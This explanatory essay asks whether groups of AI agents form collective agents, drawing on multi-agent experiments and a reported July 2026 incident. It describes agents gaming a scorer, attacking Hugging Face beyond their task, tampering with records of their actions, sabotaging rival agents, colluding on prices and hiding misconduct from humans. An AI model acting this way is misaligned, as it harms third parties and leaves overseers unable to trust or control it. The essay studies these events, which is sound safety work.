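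*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that anyone who claims a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts should have to show that the group passes tests of this kind. That is reasonable, because a group can fail them. But passing doesn't show that the group has a goal, since the lamp and its switches have perfect synergy and no goal. In the guessing game, the prompt supplied the goal. Riedl also doesn't claim that ten agents do better than one, and a single agent that chose the total itself could find the target by repeatedly halving the range.

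### Group effects and shared habits

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes freer experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The group running on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But about half of its finds were outside the folders Anthropic had told the independent agents to search, and within those folders the two methods were about equally efficient. The group did develop its own tools, and some of its agents specialized. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

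Groups did worse when their members depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, and every version was bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of conflicting changes to the shared code, which were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided such conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes merged.

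In another test, groups of four had to choose between two options. The facts all members shared pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among individual members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right, so the groups failed because their discussions did not bring out the facts their members held.

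Other results come from many agents having the same individual habit. In one run of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they all checked it so often that one run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Collusion is harder to classify as emergent collective agency. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. No seller can keep prices up alone while its rivals undercut it, so only the group can do this. The goal is not emergent, though, because every seller was told to pursue profit from the start.

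The most hostile behaviour came from three copies of one model that shared a server. Anthropic asked each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

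This sabotage would not appear in a test of one agent working undisturbed, but it might well appear if that agent faced a scripted rival. Each agent is still acting individually to pursue its own task, which Hammond and colleagues do not count as emergent behavior.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by agreeing to hold a speed contest between the three versions, and the losers then gave up the tasks their users had set them. The group had made a decision rule and followed it, even though two of its three members had instructions to avoid the outcome. This is closer to List's organised groups than anything else in these experiments, although the agent with the fastest language had pushed for the contest because it expected to win.

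### What these designs leave untested

Most of these groups were small or played scripted games. MoltBook was large and unscripted, but its agents barely communicated. In nearly every case, people also gave the group its aim. Studying a larger group with more freedom would not by itself show whether a group can have its own goals, because a higher score or a shared convention is not a goal. None of these studies let a group settle into an outcome nobody had assigned, blocked the usual route to it, and checked whether the agents found another.

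## Were the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a collective agent?

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had far more freedom than the agents in these experiments. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents in parallel. It meant each agent to work alone, on its own task in its own closed-off environment, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service. Over the next five days, many of them attacked Hugging Face, and some tampered with the records of their own actions.

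The fullest account of how the agents organised is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

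OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and agreed on the seven questions they would answer. These limits excluded earlier misbehaviour in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

A more serious limitation is that AI agents did most of the reading, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. These readers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. Such exaggeration would make the group look more like a single agent than it was.

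### From a request for help to a division of labour

The test was called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give access to the data. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had one of these tasks, and it posted the first message on the main board, asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

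The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they set out to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], assigned other agents to work on several ways of fooling the scorer. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators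 picked at random had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big].

The agents also made rules. An agent could own a shared file, post HOLD to keep others from touching it, or post VETO to stop a proposed action. One agent asked the board for consent to email a stranger and request access to some data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The rules did not always work well. One agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Others ignored holds or overwrote shared work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message.

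About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly on 11 July. Among the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments, but other agents led the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

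### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A lone agent could not have reached at least one of them, however much time it had, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and so cannot watch its own grading. With the board, it could arrange for others to receive information about the grading after it had stopped. Many attempts failed, but one agent, with technical help from about half a dozen others, eventually passed back a detail of how the scorer ran. This is an emergent capability in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and nobody had designed the group to have it.

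The agents could also learn from experiments that destroyed the agent running them, which a lone agent could not have done. One agent volunteered to try to force its environment to restart and never reported back. Within minutes, others were warning everyone on the board not to repeat the test.

The investigators' caveats are substantial, though. They did not test how hard the milestones would have been for one agent. By the end of the period they studied, the group had not achieved its main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators also could not tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

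The group may have done worse than its members would have done alone. The agents believed the scorer might disqualify them for having seen the answer to their own task, so they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. The scorer made no such check, and an agent that had found the answer and submitted it would have passed. This group might have scored badly on Li and colleagues' test, which compares a group with its best member, despite its new abilities.

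### Was there a goal that belonged only to the group?

The best evidence for a group goal is that agents risked their own tasks for what they called the "collective". PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into experiments that would probably end their chances of passing. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds". KAM1196A decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did.

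If one mind had controlled all 1,200 agents, it might well have behaved like this. It would have tried several approaches at once and used up the agents with the least left to gain. It would also have repaired damage, as one team did when a file it needed disappeared from shared storage and the file's owner stopped responding. A teammate checked how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for any veto, and then restored the file from its own copy. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate. The example of the moderation bots lacked this kind of correction.

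But the agents already had an aim in common. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so it would benefit from any cheat that worked for everyone.

The reasons agents gave for joining the attack fit this simpler explanation. METR had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each of the 100 could have several motives.

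| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the collective | 21 |

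The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is large. Most of these agents had their own reason to join.

The agents that accepted the greatest risks often had little to lose. Many had already seen the answer to their task and thought the scorer would fail them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early, but only after concluding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". By contrast, the agent that first proposed sending back information about grading withdrew from its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it had decided that the extra information was not worth the risk to its task.

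Self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Agents usually shared discoveries that were of no clear use to themselves, and METR did not notice any that left the general work to others while concentrating on their own tasks. But this helpfulness could come from the agents' individual training, without the group having a goal. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. During training, agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate, and the training had reinforced this.

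The history of the message boards can be explained in the same way. OpenAI wiped an earlier board on 6 July, and agents had built new ones by the end of 8 July. PHASEONE10841 did not know about any earlier board when it started the main one. The new boards came from a habit the model had picked up in training, although they look like a group's planned replacement for its usual route.

The events METR describes can be explained without a goal that only the group had. The coordinators and many of the volunteers wanted a cheat that would work for everyone, and said so. Their goal was therefore shared rather than emergent. The two agents in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* also shared a goal, since both wanted the higher payoff.

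The group could still have been a collective agent. Treating the board as one agent that was trying to fool the scorer predicts much of what happened, including the handovers and the switches from one approach to another. It also explains why the agents worked for days to get around an imaginary check. It doesn't predict the ignored holds, the overwritten files or the 40-second veto. Imitation explains the rush to attack Hugging Face at least as well as a common plan does, since many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One agent justified continuing partly by saying that "peers" were doing it. The group was a collective agent to some degree, and its small teams were more clearly so.

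Researchers could test this further by giving some agents solvable tasks, so that they had something to lose, or by mixing models with different training, and seeing whether the agents still made sacrifices for one another. But the investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from accessing it.

### Would testing one agent have missed the danger?

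ExploitGym was a single-agent evaluation, but hundreds of agents organised during it. A score for each agent's hacking ability would not have revealed that they would do this.

Individual agents did show warning signs. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both increased during training. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason. A long test of one agent on an impossible task might therefore have revealed that it would cheat and look for help, but it could not have shown how the agent would behave once a thousand others replied.

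OpenAI also states that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In this monitoring, AI systems check each agent's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for, and METR did not check the claim.

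People also have to act on an alarm. On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to agents using that same internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

If OpenAI is right about its monitoring, the group's plans were visible in the reasoning of individual members. That would be evidence against a hidden goal that no member had. It would not show that testing each agent alone is enough, because the monitors would have been reading the agents' reasoning while the group was at work. Changes to individual agents may also help. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

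### An authority, a tribe or a shared environment

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) argues that the agents' interactions created a new entity, which Grinbaum calls the Board. He distinguishes it from the message board, which only stored text. The Board had authority because agents treated its rules and assignments as reasons to act. It also outlasted individual members, since projects passed to successors and newcomers found conventions already in place. But it had no fixed membership, no single procedure for making decisions and no way to be held responsible. Grinbaum concludes that it was more than a statistical total but less than a corporate agent.

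The email veto and KAM1196A's promise support this view. So does the way agents worried about misconduct sometimes reported it to the board but never to a human. Grinbaum treats the agents' written reasoning as a record of their stated reasons, which may not be what caused their actions. He also compares the board to queues and markets, which constrain the people in them. A queue has rules but no goal of its own, so something can have authority over agents without being an agent itself.

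Grinbaum is also right to be suspicious of how people retell the story. News reports quickly turned many agents with different reasons for acting into a single "swarm" or "hive mind" and made it the main character. He expects later accounts to add a founding moment, like the oath that binds the fallen angels on Mount Hermon in an ancient Jewish text. The first message on the main board would be an obvious choice, although it was only a request for help and some agents were already using another board.

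In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) thinks that the agents were more like a tribe, with shared norms, sacrifices for the group and institutions that preserved knowledge over time. Morris rejects the word "swarm", which describes groups such as flocks of birds, where each member reacts to its neighbours. "Tribe" fits the handovers, the vetoes and the use of precedent better, although the rush to join the attack looks more like a swarm.

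Other parts of Morris's comparison go too far. Calling other agents "peers" is weak evidence that the agents were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community", as he writes. METR found that when the agents tampered with records, they were almost always trying to fool an automated scorer, whereas Morris likens the tampering to people managing their reputations. The models had also already learned words such as "veto", "owner" and "sacrifice" from human writing, as Grinbaum points out, so they did not have to invent these institutions from nothing. That makes it less striking than Morris suggests that they repeated steps that took human beings far longer.

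Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety will depend on the environment that agents share. The incident illustrates this, since the agents could not have organised without somewhere to leave messages. Afterwards, OpenAI removed the shared service from this research environment and isolated high-risk agents more strictly. Such measures work whether or not a group counts as an agent, but they are harder to apply outside a laboratory, where people often want their agents to communicate.

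### Who is responsible for what a group of agents does?

In his interview with Franklin and Rachman, List describes "responsibility gaps", in which someone suffers harm but nobody can trace it to a particular person's actions or omissions. The law has partly closed such gaps for companies. A corporation can be liable even when none of its employees or directors is, and a court can make it pay compensation. List suggests this as a template for thinking about AI but doubts that it carries over completely. A court can take a corporation's assets, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a group of AI agents.

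It may also be hard to say which agents did what. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability, points out that AI agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. The agents on the message board were mostly copies of one model. They came and went, and at least once an agent posted under another's name.

There was little need to hold the group responsible, because OpenAI had trained the models, switched off some safeguards for the test, and restarted its experiments on 7 July after an earlier break-in. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Grinbaum warns that blaming a "rogue AI collective" can draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. Even if the group was partly an agent, those people would be no less responsible, just as a company's liability does not excuse a careless director.

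The problem becomes harder when the agents have different owners. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) notes that the agents in July were one population with one owner, and expects agents from many people and organisations to interact routinely. Together, these agents might settle on a price or a rule that harms someone, even though no owner chose it. Baronchelli asks whether the person harmed could reach anyone with the authority to correct it.
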